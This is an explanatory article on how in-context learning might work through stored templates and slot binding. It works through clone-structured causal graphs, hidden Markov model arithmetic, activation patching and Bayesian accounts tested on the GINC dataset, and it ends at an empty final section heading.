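# Template and slot-binding accounts of in-context learning in interpretable sequence models

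## What is in-context learning, and what does the template account say about it?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained sequence model to perform a task that its prompt indicates, with no further training of the model. The prompt can be very short. This one consists of a list, the same list in another order, and a second list:

`[ P Q R S ] [ S R Q P ] / [ K M N T ] [`

Most people will continue with T N M K and a closing bracket. Large language models can do tasks like this too, which seems odd because their basic training consists of predicting the next piece of a text, with no separate training on following examples. The template account, one family of explanations, holds roughly that the model already has a stored pattern for reversing a list and only has to put the new letters into it.

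A *token* is the unit of text that a model reads. In the prompt above, each letter, bracket and slash can count as one token. Real tokenisers can split a single word into several tokens. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available language model, uses four tokens for "Colosseum". A *sequence model* assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, usually by *next-token prediction*, which means computing a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. To generate longer text, a program picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Finishing the reversed list takes five runs.

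*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made the term "in-context learning" common. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Brown and colleagues typically put 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt, followed by a new case, and did not change any parameters. Fine-tuning, the usual method at the time, would have adjusted the parameters on thousands of labelled examples. On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still distinguishes in-context learning by the fact that it leaves the parameters unchanged.

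Some researchers use the term more broadly. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measure it as the fall in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, whatever its subject. The template account mainly concerns the narrower sense, in which examples or instructions specify a task. Neither sense is limited to one kind of network, which matters here because the template account was developed in a model that is not a transformer. *Nested Learning* (2025) points out that the original definition fits any language model, although later work often formalised it for transformers alone.

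Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training. Sewon Min, who has studied which features of example prompts matter, leans towards recognition. In an interview in The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, Min says the prompt mainly helps to locate abilities the model acquired earlier.

### The three-part proposal

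According to the template account, in-context learning fills a familiar structure with content that can be new. Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues describe three steps in *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (2023). During training, the model learns *templates*, stored patterns that fix how positions relate to one another but not which tokens fill them. Given a prompt, the model then retrieves a template that fits it. Finally, it binds the prompt's tokens to the template's *slots*, the places that a token can fill.

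Suppose the training text contained `[ A B C D ] [ D C B A ]`. A model could memorise that sequence, but this wouldn't help it reverse P, Q, R and S. Or it could store a template with four slots in brackets, followed by the same four slots in reverse order in a second pair of brackets. When P, Q, R and S fill the slots, the template produces S R Q P, and it reverses any other four letters in the same way.

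Retrieval is harder when several templates have the same brackets. Slides by Swaminathan and colleagues for the NeurIPS 2023 conference use reversal and two circular shifts as examples. Given P Q R S, reversal produces S R Q P, the forward shift moves the last item to the front to produce S P Q R, and the backward shift moves the first item to the end to produce Q R S P. Only reversal agrees with the prompt, but the model can't tell this until it has put the letters in the slots. It therefore has to combine retrieval with binding, by filling in several candidate templates and keeping the one that is consistent with the prompt.

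In the template account, removing templates, retrieval or binding would each cause a different failure. A model without templates would have only particular sequences to draw on, so it would fail on a new ordering of familiar letters. A model with templates but no retrieval could reverse or shift a list, but could not select the operation the prompt called for. It would begin the answer above sometimes with T and sometimes with M, and more worked examples would not make it more accurate. A model without binding would do well on lists of letters that already belong to its stored pattern but fail on other letters, even with a complete worked example in the prompt.

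Success on unfamiliar tokens therefore matters a great deal to the account. Swaminathan and colleagues argue that retrieval alone cannot produce it, and that the Bayesian inference explanation of in-context learning involves only retrieval. Other rival explanations appeal to implicit gradient descent within the network or to circuits that copy earlier text. The test is cleanest in a small model with a known training set. A commercial language model has been trained on nearly every letter in nearly every role, so its success on the list above is weak evidence of binding.

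The formal word for such a template is *schema*, a term from psychology. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett popularised it in *Remembering* (1932) as a name for the organised past experience that shapes what people recall. For instance, English readers who retold an unfamiliar Native American story tended to change it to fit conventions they knew. Later cognitive scientists such as David Rumelhart gave schemas explicit variables. A schema for buying has places for a buyer, a seller and some goods, and each purchase fills them differently. A template with slots is close to Rumelhart's version.

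### Hidden Markov models and how they learn

Swaminathan and colleagues developed their proposal in a *clone-structured causal graph*, a restricted kind of hidden Markov model. A *hidden Markov model* treats a sequence as the output of a hidden process that moves from state to state and emits one visible symbol at each step. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain it with a diary in which a man records how many ice creams he ate each day. The weather is the hidden state, and the number of ice creams is the visible symbol. The first day is hot with probability 0.8 and cold with probability 0.2. Two matrices specify the rest of the model. The *transition matrix* holds the probabilities of moving between hidden states, and the *emission matrix* holds the probability that each state produces each symbol.

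| Today's weather | Hot tomorrow | Cold tomorrow | 1 ice cream today | 2 today | 3 today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Say the diary reads three ice creams, then one. A hot first day with three ice creams has probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and a cold one has 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. On that evidence the first day was hot with a probability of about 94%. For the second day, the model carries both possibilities through the transition matrix and multiplies by the chance of a single ice cream:

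- hot: 0.32 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0404
- cold: 0.32 × 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.069

So the second day was probably cold (63%). One more step of the same arithmetic gives the probabilities for the third entry: 0.34 for one ice cream, 0.40 for two, and 0.26 for three. This is next-token prediction, where the tokens are ice cream counts.

In a hidden Markov model, the next state depends only on the current one, so the current state is the model's only memory of earlier tokens. To continue correctly after B in `[ A B C D ] [ D C B A ]`, the model needs one hidden state for B in the first list and another for B in the reversed list, even though both emit the same letter.

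*Expectation-maximisation* estimates the two matrices when the hidden states are unlabelled. If the states were labelled, the matrices could be estimated by counting. For example, if three ice creams were eaten on three of four hot days, the estimated probability of eating three on a hot day would be 3/4. Without labels, the method alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current matrices and the whole sequence to compute the probability of each hidden state at each point. The maximisation step treats those probabilities as fractional counts and re-estimates the matrices.

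In one round on the two-day diary, the expectation step counts the first day as 0.94 of a hot day and the second as 0.37, about 1.31 hot days in all. Three ice creams were eaten only on the first day, so the estimated chance of eating three on a hot day rises from 0.4 to 0.94/1.31, or about 0.72. The new matrices are then used to re-estimate the weather, and the two steps repeat until the numbers settle. No round makes the observed diary less probable, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is better only than those close to it. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the starting values matter a lot in practice.

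When a prompt contains new tokens, Swaminathan and colleagues freeze the transition matrix, which holds the pattern, and re-estimate some of the emission matrix, which determines the tokens that fill the pattern.

### Attention heads and the residual stream

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

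An *attention head* moves information between positions. It reads from the residual streams of the current and earlier positions and writes to the current one, never drawing on later text. If xⱼ is the vector at position j, the head adds the following to position i:

W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_V · xⱼ

For each prompt, the head computes weights Aᵢⱼ that set how much position i draws on each position j. What information moves, and how it is written to position i, depends on the matrices W_V and W_O, which are fixed after training. Elhage and colleagues emphasise that where a head reads is separable from what it carries. This separation suggests how a transformer might implement a template. To begin the answer T N M K, it must fetch T from the end of the second list, and in principle one part of the network could represent "the last item" while another carries the letter. Experiments are needed to establish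 whether trained transformers divide the work this way.

Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each position separately. Some attention heads are *induction heads*, a well-studied type that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that came right after it, and makes that token more likely to be predicted next. For example, if a text contains A B and later A again, an induction head raises the predicted probability of B.

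Literal induction gives the wrong answer on the reversed list. The only T before the answer's first T is followed by a closing bracket, so the rule predicts a bracket where the task requires N. Olsson and colleagues suspect that looser versions of the same circuit, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for much more of in-context learning than literal copying does.

### Activation patching

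Researchers often use *activation patching* to find out which parts of a network produce a behaviour. They copy internal activity from one run of a model into another and see what effect it has. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the basic procedure. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They run the model on the first prompt and save its activations, the vectors it computes along the way. They then run it on the second prompt, but overwrite one activation with its saved counterpart. They check whether the answer has moved from Rome towards Paris, and repeat the process for other layers and positions.

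In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the Eiffel Tower is the source. In layer 20, the vector at "Tower" is closest to the token "France", and "Paris" is third. Copying this vector into the same layer of the Colosseum prompt changes the model's answer from Rome to Paris.

The direction of the copy affects what the result means. Copying an activation from a working run into a spoiled one tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while copying a spoiled activation into a working run tests whether the original was *necessary*. Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary components to show how much these tests can disagree. If the output needs both components, restoring one alone doesn't repair it, but spoiling either one breaks it. If the output needs only one of them, restoring either repairs it, and spoiling either does no harm. Transformers contain backup heads that behave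 like the second case, which can make an important head look less important than it is.

Patching also reveals only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment can test. For example, two prompts might list the same letters, with one reversing the list and the other shifting it. If copying an activation from the reversing prompt into the shifting prompt makes the model reverse the list, that activation carries information about the rule. Two reversing prompts with different letters would instead help locate information about the letters. The template account predicts that an experimenter can change the rule without changing the letters, and vice versa. Such results need some caution, because *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that the choice of metric and the method of corrupting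 a prompt can change which components seem to matter.

### Why start with a small model

Researchers who use patching on a large network have to find the relevant parts by trial. In a hidden Markov model, a researcher can read the transition matrix directly, draw it as a graph and follow the path that reverses a list. When the model fails, the researcher can see whether the path was missing, the prompt led to the wrong path, or the right path still emitted the old letters. That is a good reason to work out a hypothesis in a small model first. Elhage and colleagues made a similar choice for transformers, studying networks with at most two layers and no multilayer perceptrons at a time when GPT-3 had 96 layers.

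A small model may learn in context differently from a large one. Research on induction heads shows how hard it is to extend a finding from small models to large ones. Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers and disabled attention heads more than 50,000 times. They rate their evidence that induction heads perform most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large ones.

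Clone-structured causal graphs differ more from large language models than two-layer transformers do. One important difference is that the graph binds new tokens by changing entries in its emission matrix, which is one of its parameters. This hardly counts as in-context learning under a strict reading of Brown and colleagues' definition, which allows no weight updates. A transformer's weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt, so it must bind tokens in its activations. Swaminathan and colleagues conjecture that a transformer could spread the few updates their model needs across its layers in a single pass, but only experiments on transformers can show whether they are right.

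## How does a clone-structured causal graph store a pattern as a template?

A clone-structured causal graph is a hidden Markov model in which each hidden state always emits the same token. The ice cream diary model doesn't meet this condition, because a hot day could produce one, two or three ice creams. Different states can emit the same token, and such states are called *clones* of one another. Since each state's token is fixed, the model stores the patterns it has learned entirely in its transitions between states.

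The probability of a sequence of tokens x₁ to x_N is

P(x₁, …, x_N) = Σ P(z₁) P(x₁ | z₁) · ∏ P(zₙ | zₙ₋₁) P(xₙ | zₙ)

where zₙ is the hidden state at position n. The product runs from n = 2 to N, and the sum runs over every possible sequence of hidden states. Entry Tᵢⱼ of the transition matrix T is the probability of moving from state i to state j. Entry Eᵢⱼ of the emission matrix E is the probability that state i emits token j. Each row of E holds a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so a path through a state with the wrong token contributes nothing to the sum. Only paths made of clones of the observed tokens remain:

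P(x₁, …, x_N) = Σ P(z₁) · ∏ P(zₙ | zₙ₋₁), with each zₙ a clone of xₙ

In the full model, each transition also depends on an action, because the model first described an agent walking around a room. Swaminathan and colleagues treat text as having only one action, moving on to the next token, so the action drops out of the formula.

Dedieu, Gothoskar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning higher-order sequential structure with cloned HMMs*, point out that any hidden Markov model can be rewritten to satisfy the restriction on emissions if it is given enough states. The ice cream diary needs six states, one for each combination of weather and number eaten, so that each number has a hot clone and a cold clone. The chance of going from any hot state to "hot, three ice creams" is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The six-state model gives every diary the same probability as the original two-state model.

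### From data compression to maps of rooms

Cloning comes from dynamic Markov coding, a data compression method from 1987. Suppose a text contains the sequences A C E and B C D. A model with one state per letter doesn't record whether A or B came before C, so it also predicts A C D. Dynamic Markov coding splits C into two copies, one leading from A to E and the other from B to D. It makes these splits greedily, one at a time, and on some sequences it makes far too many copies.

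Dedieu and colleagues built a cloned hidden Markov model by giving each token a fixed number of clones before training, then using expectation-maximisation to learn how to use them. In one test, they used an artificial source in which a 0 always led to a 1 eight symbols later, and a 2 always led to a 3, with partly random symbols in between. The model needs only two clones of each in-between symbol, one for sequences that began with 0 and one for sequences that began with 2. A model that predicts from a fixed window of recent symbols would have to store every combination that can fill the gap.

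The cloned model was harder to train than the small size of its solution suggests. It encoded the sequence in 0.446 bits per symbol, close to the best possible figure of 0.444, but only when its transitions were updated after every batch of 400 symbols. When they were updated once per pass through the data, it did no better than an ordinary hidden Markov model with the same number of states, which needed 0.556 bits per symbol.

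Dedieu and colleagues also trained cloned models on the characters of eight English texts, including *Moby-Dick* and *Paradise Lost*. The cloned models predicted unseen text from all eight better than LSTMs, then the standard neural networks for the task. On *Paradise Lost*, the cloned model needed 1.73 bits per character and the LSTM needed 1.78, where lower is better. However, the training sets had at most 750,000 characters, and Dedieu and colleagues suspected that LSTMs needed more data.

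*Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) presented the version with actions, then called a "clone-structured cognitive graph", as a model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. An agent wandered around a room with 48 locations but only four floor colours, so colour alone gave little information about the agent's location. From 50,000 steps of colours and movements, the model recovered the layout of the room, with separate clones for locations of the same colour. The model had no built-in representation of space, but it learned which state follows which, and the graph of those transitions had the shape of the room.

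Large, uniform rooms were harder for the model to learn. It learned a 6 × 8 room where only the places near the walls looked distinctive, but in a 9 × 11 room it did not distinguish some middle locations from each other.

### When contexts split and when they merge

Words, like floor colours, can be ambiguous. Swaminathan and colleagues use the phrases "river bank resort" and "one bank robber" as an example. If "bank" has a single state and the two phrases are equally common, the model gives "resort" and "robber" a probability of 0.5 each after "river bank". With *context separation*, "bank" has two clones, one reached from "river" and the other from "one", and the model gives "resort" a probability of 1 after "river bank".

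Sharing a clone has the opposite effect. Suppose the training text consists of "milk and honey" and "bread and butter", equally often, and both phrases pass through the same clone of "and". The model starts with "milk" half the time, always moves on to "and", and then chooses "honey" or "butter" with equal probability. So

P("milk and butter") = 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25

which is also the probability of "milk and honey". The model has never seen "milk and butter", but it treats the phrase as perfectly normal. Swaminathan and colleagues call this *transitive generalisation*. If each phrase has its own clone of "and", the sum has one term for each clone:

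P("milk and butter") = 0.5 × 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 × 1 = 0

The first term uses the clone of "and" that follows "milk", but that clone never leads to "butter". The second term uses the other clone, which leads to "butter" but never follows "milk".

The "bank" phrases and the food phrases have the same form, so nothing in these four phrases indicates that "bank" should split and "and" should not. A model that only maximises the probability of its training data would split both, because two clones of "and" give each food phrase a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.25 when the phrases share one clone. *A Biologically Interpretable Cognitive Architecture for Online Structuring of Episodic Memories* (Dzhivelikian and Panov, 2025) makes the general point that a hidden Markov model fits its data best when it stores every sequence separately, but then does not generalise.

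Something else must therefore make the phrases share clones. One possible cause is that the number of clones is fixed, so there may be too few to give every context its own. Another is that the rest of the text may join foods with "and" in nearly every combination. Knowing the first food then hardly helps to predict the second, so a separate clone of "and" for each first food would barely improve prediction.

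Trained models do share clones between contexts. The model that Dedieu and colleagues trained on *Paradise Lost* could produce "rattle", a word missing from its training text, because "battle" shared a clone of the letter t with words such as "grateful" that contain "rat". George and colleagues found similar sharing in a model trained on separate walks through two rooms that overlapped in a 3 × 3 patch. The model had enough clones to represent the rooms separately, but it used the same ones for the patch in both, so it could plan routes from one room into the other that no walk had taken. It used different clones for a second, identical-looking patch in the first room because the surroundings were different.

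### A circuit for reversing a list

A graph for reversing the list A B C D needs two clones of each letter, one for the original list and one for the answer. It needs two clones of each bracket as well. With numbers to tell the clones apart, the graph is a single chain:

`[₁ → A₁ → B₁ → C₁ → D₁ → ]₁ → [₂ → D₂ → C₂ → B₂ → A₂ → ]₂`

Every arrow has probability 1. States B₁ and B₂ both emit B, but the model predicts C after B₁ and A after B₂. Given the prompt `[ A B C D ] [`, the only path that emits these tokens ends at `[₂`, and from there the chain emits D C B A and a closing bracket.

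Lists of different lengths require branches. Swaminathan and colleagues show a circuit that reverses lists of three to five items, in which the closing bracket marks the list's length and so determines the branch. For example, the lists A B C, A B C D and A B C D E can share the chain from A₁ to E₁. If all three are equally common, the model assigns probability 1/3 to a closing bracket and 2/3 to D after C₁, and 1/2 each to a bracket and E after D₁.

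The bracket's state has to carry this information forward, so each length needs its own clone of the closing bracket and of the opening bracket that follows:

- three items: `C₁ → ]₃ → [₃ → C₂`
- four items: `D₁ → ]₄ → [₄ → D₂`
- five items: `E₁ → ]₅ → [₅ → E₂`

If the three lengths shared these bracket clones, the model would begin every answer with C, D or E at random. Once the answer has begun, the branches can merge, so all three lengths share the chain E₂ → D₂ → C₂ → B₂ → A₂ but enter it at different points. This circuit has 18 states, while three separate chains would have 36.

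The circuit has no path for a list of six items, so it would give such a list a probability of zero. More states would allow longer lists, but no finite graph can reverse lists of every length, because the state at the middle bracket would need to distinguish infinitely many cases. The circuit is also specific to its letters, and reverses P Q R S only after the tokens of some states have changed.

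### Slots, clone structure and schemas

Changing those tokens one state at a time could break the pattern. If A₁ began to emit P while A₂ still emitted A, the answer would no longer be the reverse of the list. The model therefore needs a record of which states must change together. *Graph schemas as abstractions for transfer learning, inference, and planning* (Guntupalli, Raju and colleagues, 2023) gives the definitions that Swaminathan and colleagues later adopted for text.

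The *clone structure* C is a function that assigns each hidden state to a group, and each group is a *slot*. States i and i′ belong to the same slot exactly when C(i) = C(i′). An emission matrix *respects* the clone structure if all states in a slot emit the same token:

if C(i) = C(i′), then Eᵢⱼ = Eᵢ′ⱼ for every token j

The four-item reversal chain has six slots, one for each letter and one for each kind of bracket. A₁ and A₂ share a slot, so if one emits P, the other must too.

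| Term | Parts | In the reversal example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded schema | {T, C, E} | Reverses A B C D |
| Ungrounded schema with clone structure | {T, C} | Reverses any four items, once they fill the slots |
| Schema | T | A chain of twelve states |

The last row shows that T alone can leave out the most important part of a pattern. A circuit that copies a four-item list is also a chain of twelve states with the same transition matrix as the reversal circuit, and the two differ only in C. In the reversal circuit, the second state shares a slot with the eleventh, the third with the tenth, and so on, while in the copying circuit the second shares a slot with the eighth and the third with the ninth. The template for reversing a list is therefore the pair {T, C}, even though T alone is formally called the "schema".

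For a room, T contains much more, because it records which places are next to each other. George and colleagues trained a model in one room, froze T, and put the agent in a second room with the same layout but different observations. The agent took 20 steps along the edge of the new room, and the model used them to learn new emissions. The model could then plan the shortest way back to the start through places the agent had never visited.

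The clone structure helps even in rooms. Guntupalli and colleagues trained models on five types of room, including a U-shape and a square with a hole in it. They put the agent in rooms of various sizes with scrambled observations and measured how many steps it took to identify the matching type. The agent needed at most 95 steps with the clone structure and up to 255 with T alone.

### How training builds the graph

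Training starts by setting how many clones each token gets, which fixes E. Swaminathan and colleagues make this number proportional to the number of distinct contexts in which the token occurs in the training text, and call the multiplier the *over-allocation ratio*. The transition probabilities start out random, and expectation-maximisation improves them as in the ice cream diary, except that it never re-estimates the emissions.

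Fixed emissions also reduce computation. In an ordinary model with H hidden states, each round takes on the order of H² operations per token, because any state could have produced any token. In a cloned model with M clones per token, it takes on the order of M², because only the clones of the current and next tokens matter. If the H states are divided evenly among the 26 letters and a space, this is 27² = 729 times fewer operations.

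Training usually adds a *pseudocount*, a small constant κ, to the expected count of every transition:

Tᵢⱼ = (countᵢⱼ + κ) / Σₖ (countᵢₖ + κ)

Suppose a model has 360 states and a pseudocount of κ = 0.002, and one of its states has 100 recorded exits, all to the same next state. Each other transition from that state then gets a probability of 0.002/100.72, or about 0.00002, instead of zero. George and colleagues report that the pseudocount helps training converge and removes redundant clones. It also keeps the probability of an unfamiliar sequence above zero. It raises the probability of "milk and milk" as much as that of "milk and butter", so its effect differs from transitive generalisation.

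The last stage is *Viterbi training*. Whereas expectation-maximisation spreads fractional counts over many possible paths, Viterbi training finds the most probable path through the hidden states, re-estimates T from the transitions on that path alone, and repeats. Clones that the path never visits drop out. In one 6 × 8 room, George and colleagues' model had 360 states, and after 1,000 rounds of expectation-maximisation its most probable path used 48, one for each location. Swaminathan and colleagues ran 500 rounds of expectation-maximisation and 10 of Viterbi training for their lists and matrices.

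### Reading the result

A trained transition matrix can be drawn as a graph, with a node for each state and an arrow for each transition whose probability is not negligible. Each state emits only one token, so its node can be labeled with that token. Standard network algorithms can find clusters in the graph. In the character models of Dedieu and colleagues, the clusters corresponded to words and parts of words. George and colleagues applied the same approach to a maze of 16 connected rooms. Some rooms were split into two or three clusters, but no cluster spanned two rooms.

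The weak connections in a learned clone graph are mostly noise, so anyone reading the graph has to choose a cutoff. In *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs*, Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues (2026) trained clone graphs by gradient descent and compared them with the true maps of four environments. When they drew every transition with a probability above 0.01, they found all the real connections, but only 16% to 44% of the connections they drew were real. When they kept only the connections that the most probable path used regularly, 95% to 100% were real.

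The size of the graph also makes it hard to interpret. A character model with 30,000 states has 900 million possible transitions. Dedieu and colleagues could set about 99% of them to zero without hurting its predictions, but that leaves about nine million. A researcher can follow one circuit through such a graph, but could hardly understand all of it.

### Why the graphs are hard to scale

The number of states grows with the number of contexts the model has to tell apart. In the extreme case, memorising a text takes one state for every token in it. The transition matrix grows with the square of the number of states, although a sparse matrix takes less storage.

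The growth is steep because the hidden state is a single variable. George and colleagues trained a model on an agent that ran four laps of a track with 12 positions and received a reward at the end. To predict the reward, the model had to count the laps, so it learned a separate clone of every position for every lap, 48 in all. A *factorised* model would hold the position in one variable with 12 values and the lap in another with four, and anything it learned about a position would apply to every lap.

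Lists make the problem much worse. To reverse any list of four letters without changing its emissions, a model would have to store the whole list at the middle bracket. With 26 letters, that bracket would need 26⁴ = 456,976 clones, one for each possible list. Four separate variables with 26 values each could hold the same information. Slots also remove the need for a clone per list, because one chain can serve every list if its tokens can change. But slots don't reduce the number of clones needed when the contexts themselves multiply, as with the laps. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest a factorised hidden state and connections that skip over steps, and leave both to future work.

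*Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated agent that must visit four places in a fixed order to collect rewards. The places change from one block of trials to the next. The agent's model has a lower level that stores a map of the maze and an upper level that stores the order of the goals. A learned link between the levels plays much the same role as an emission matrix. With an ordinary clone graph on the upper level, the agent learned a new four-step cycle for each of the two blocks it trained on. With the separate link, it needed only one cycle and relearned the link for each block.

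Another difficulty is that someone has to choose the number of clones before training. In one of the rooms Nikzad and colleagues tested, 16 places in the middle looked the same. Giving 20 clones to that observation and four to each of the others reduced the model from 201 states to 57, and it still found every connection. Nikzad and colleagues chose these numbers by hand, however, and they name automatic recruitment of clones as the most immediate open problem. Their largest environment had 87 places and took 151 states.

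Dzhivelikian and Panov's model creates a new hidden state whenever its prediction fails, and later groups states that lead to similar futures. It needs no fixed supply of clones, but the grouping is only reliable once the groups are fairly large and mostly correct, which is hard to ensure when the true locations are unknown. *Learning dynamic cognitive map with autonomous navigation* describes an agent that explores environments of 7 to 23 rooms and builds its map as it goes, by linking places it has visited to places it expects to find. All four extensions deal with navigation, and none trains a clone graph on text.

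## How does a prompt pick out the right stored template?

A trained clone-structured causal graph can hold many patterns, and one token can have clones in several of them. Retrieval means working out which clones the prompt has probably passed through. As in the ice cream diary example, each new token moves probability towards the parts of the graph that predicted it. The graph has retrieved a template when nearly all the probability is on that template's states.

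### Two patterns and three tokens

Suppose a graph has three tokens, A, B and C, and two stored patterns, each with its own clone of every token. The forward pattern usually runs A → B → C → A, and the backward pattern usually runs A → C → B → A. In both, the usual next token has probability 0.8 and the other one 0.2. No transitions connect the two patterns. Both use the three tokens equally often, so only their order distinguishes the patterns.

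When a token arrives, each of its clones j gets a new probability:

new probability of j ∝ Σᵢ (old probability of i) × Tᵢⱼ

States that emit other tokens get zero, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the prompt A B C, the update goes like this:

| Token | Forward clone | Backward clone | After dividing by the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | equal | equal | 0.50 and 0.50 |
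| B | 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.80 and 0.20 |
| C | 0.80 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.94 and 0.06 |

The next token is A with probability 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.76. If the third token had been A instead of C, both products would have been 0.16, and the model would be back at even odds.

Swaminathan and colleagues complete prompts slightly differently, by finding the single most probable path through the hidden states and continuing from its end. For A B C, that path runs through the forward clones, so both methods give A. The two methods can disagree when the evidence is weak. If one path has probability 0.4 and leads to A, while two others have probability 0.3 each and lead to B, the best path gives A even though B is more likely.

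There is some evidence that transformers track the same probabilities. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states and calculated the ideal state probabilities for each input. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream recovered those probabilities closely, even for the 80% of inputs not used to fit the map. For another process, distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between ideal state probabilities (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31), so the network kept information about the hidden state that it did not need to predict the next token.

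A linear map shows only that the information is present. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* that the early layers of pretrained language models can contain similar information that later layers bypass.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that in-context learning can be understood as this kind of updating. They assume that every training document has a hidden *concept*, which determines how its hidden states follow one another. In short biographies, for example, a name usually leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. A model that predicts long documents well has to work out the concept from the text so far, and it can do the same with a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian",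 "Marie Curie was". In symbols, with a sum in place of their integral:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all concepts. As examples accumulate, the last factor concentrates on one concept, and the predictions become those of that concept. The inference is "implicit" because nobody programs it in; the best possible next-token predictor would make it on such documents.

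The difficulty is that prompts don't look like training documents. A biography rarely goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each boundary between examples can supply misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that the error still falls to the lowest possible level, as the number of examples grows, if every wrong concept θ satisfies

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

Here θ* is the right concept and j runs over the k tokens of an example. KLⱼ is the average log evidence that token j gives for θ* over θ. The right-hand side bounds the error from the unnatural start of each example and from the delimiter, the token that separates examples.

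With the forward and backward patterns, each transition multiplies the odds of the right pattern by 4 with probability 0.8 and divides them by 4 with probability 0.2, so the log odds rise by an average of 0.6 × ln 4 = 0.83. If a boundary between examples can divide the odds by up to 4, it can lower the log odds by up to 1.39. A two-token example has only one transition, so its average gain may not cover this loss, and adding more such examples isn't guaranteed to pick out the right pattern. A three-token example has two transitions and gains 1.66 on average, which is enough to cover the loss.

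The length of each example, k, is therefore especially important in this theory. Xie and colleagues show that when two concepts are too similar to satisfy the condition, the excess error still shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k. They also tested the effect of length on GPT-3, using a task in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Accuracy was 70.7% with five long examples and 69.8% with five short ones, even though the test passages were short. The difference is in the predicted direction but very small.

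### The GINC dataset

Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, GINC (Generative In-Context learning), to test the theory. Its hidden states combine an *entity*, such as Einstein, with a *property*, such as nationality. A table with ten entities and ten properties holds the token for each combination. A concept is a matrix of transition probabilities between properties, and the training data mix five of them. All five use the same table and therefore the same vocabulary, so a single token is weak evidence of which concept produced it.

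The training set has 1,000 documents of 10,240 tokens each. Swaminathan and colleagues describe the documents as independent sentences joined together, but Xie and colleagues themselves describe each one as a continuous run of a single concept, in which the entity stays the same from one token to the next at least 90% of the time.

The test prompts do restart. For each prompt, the generator chooses one of the five concepts and a starting property. For each example, it draws a new entity, runs the concept for 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens and adds a delimiter. A prompt contains 0 to 64 complete examples, followed by one without its last token, which the model has to predict. There are 2,500 prompts for each combination of example length and number of complete examples.

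Both transformers and LSTMs became more accurate with more examples and with longer ones. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and prompts containing 64 ten-token examples, a 4-layer transformer scored 60.2%, a 16-layer one 84.7% and an LSTM 95.8%. When Xie and colleagues trained a transformer on one concept instead of a mixture, extra examples made no difference, because there was no concept left to identify. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) makes the related theoretical point that the loss on a prompt depends on how many separate processes were mixed in the training data.

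Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, retrained GPT-2-style models on GINC and fitted a formula derived from Bayes' theorem to their in-context learning curves. Only models with at least three layers learned in context. When fitted to the first 5% of each curve, the formula predicted the rest better than three alternatives (a normalised error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the next best). The fitted prior probabilities of the five concepts were roughly equal, as in the training data. Longer examples contributed more to learning than short ones.

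The theory fits less well with the finding that reordering the same four examples changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Order would affect an ideal predictor only through the boundaries between examples, so the trained networks were at best rough approximations of one.

### The clone graph on GINC

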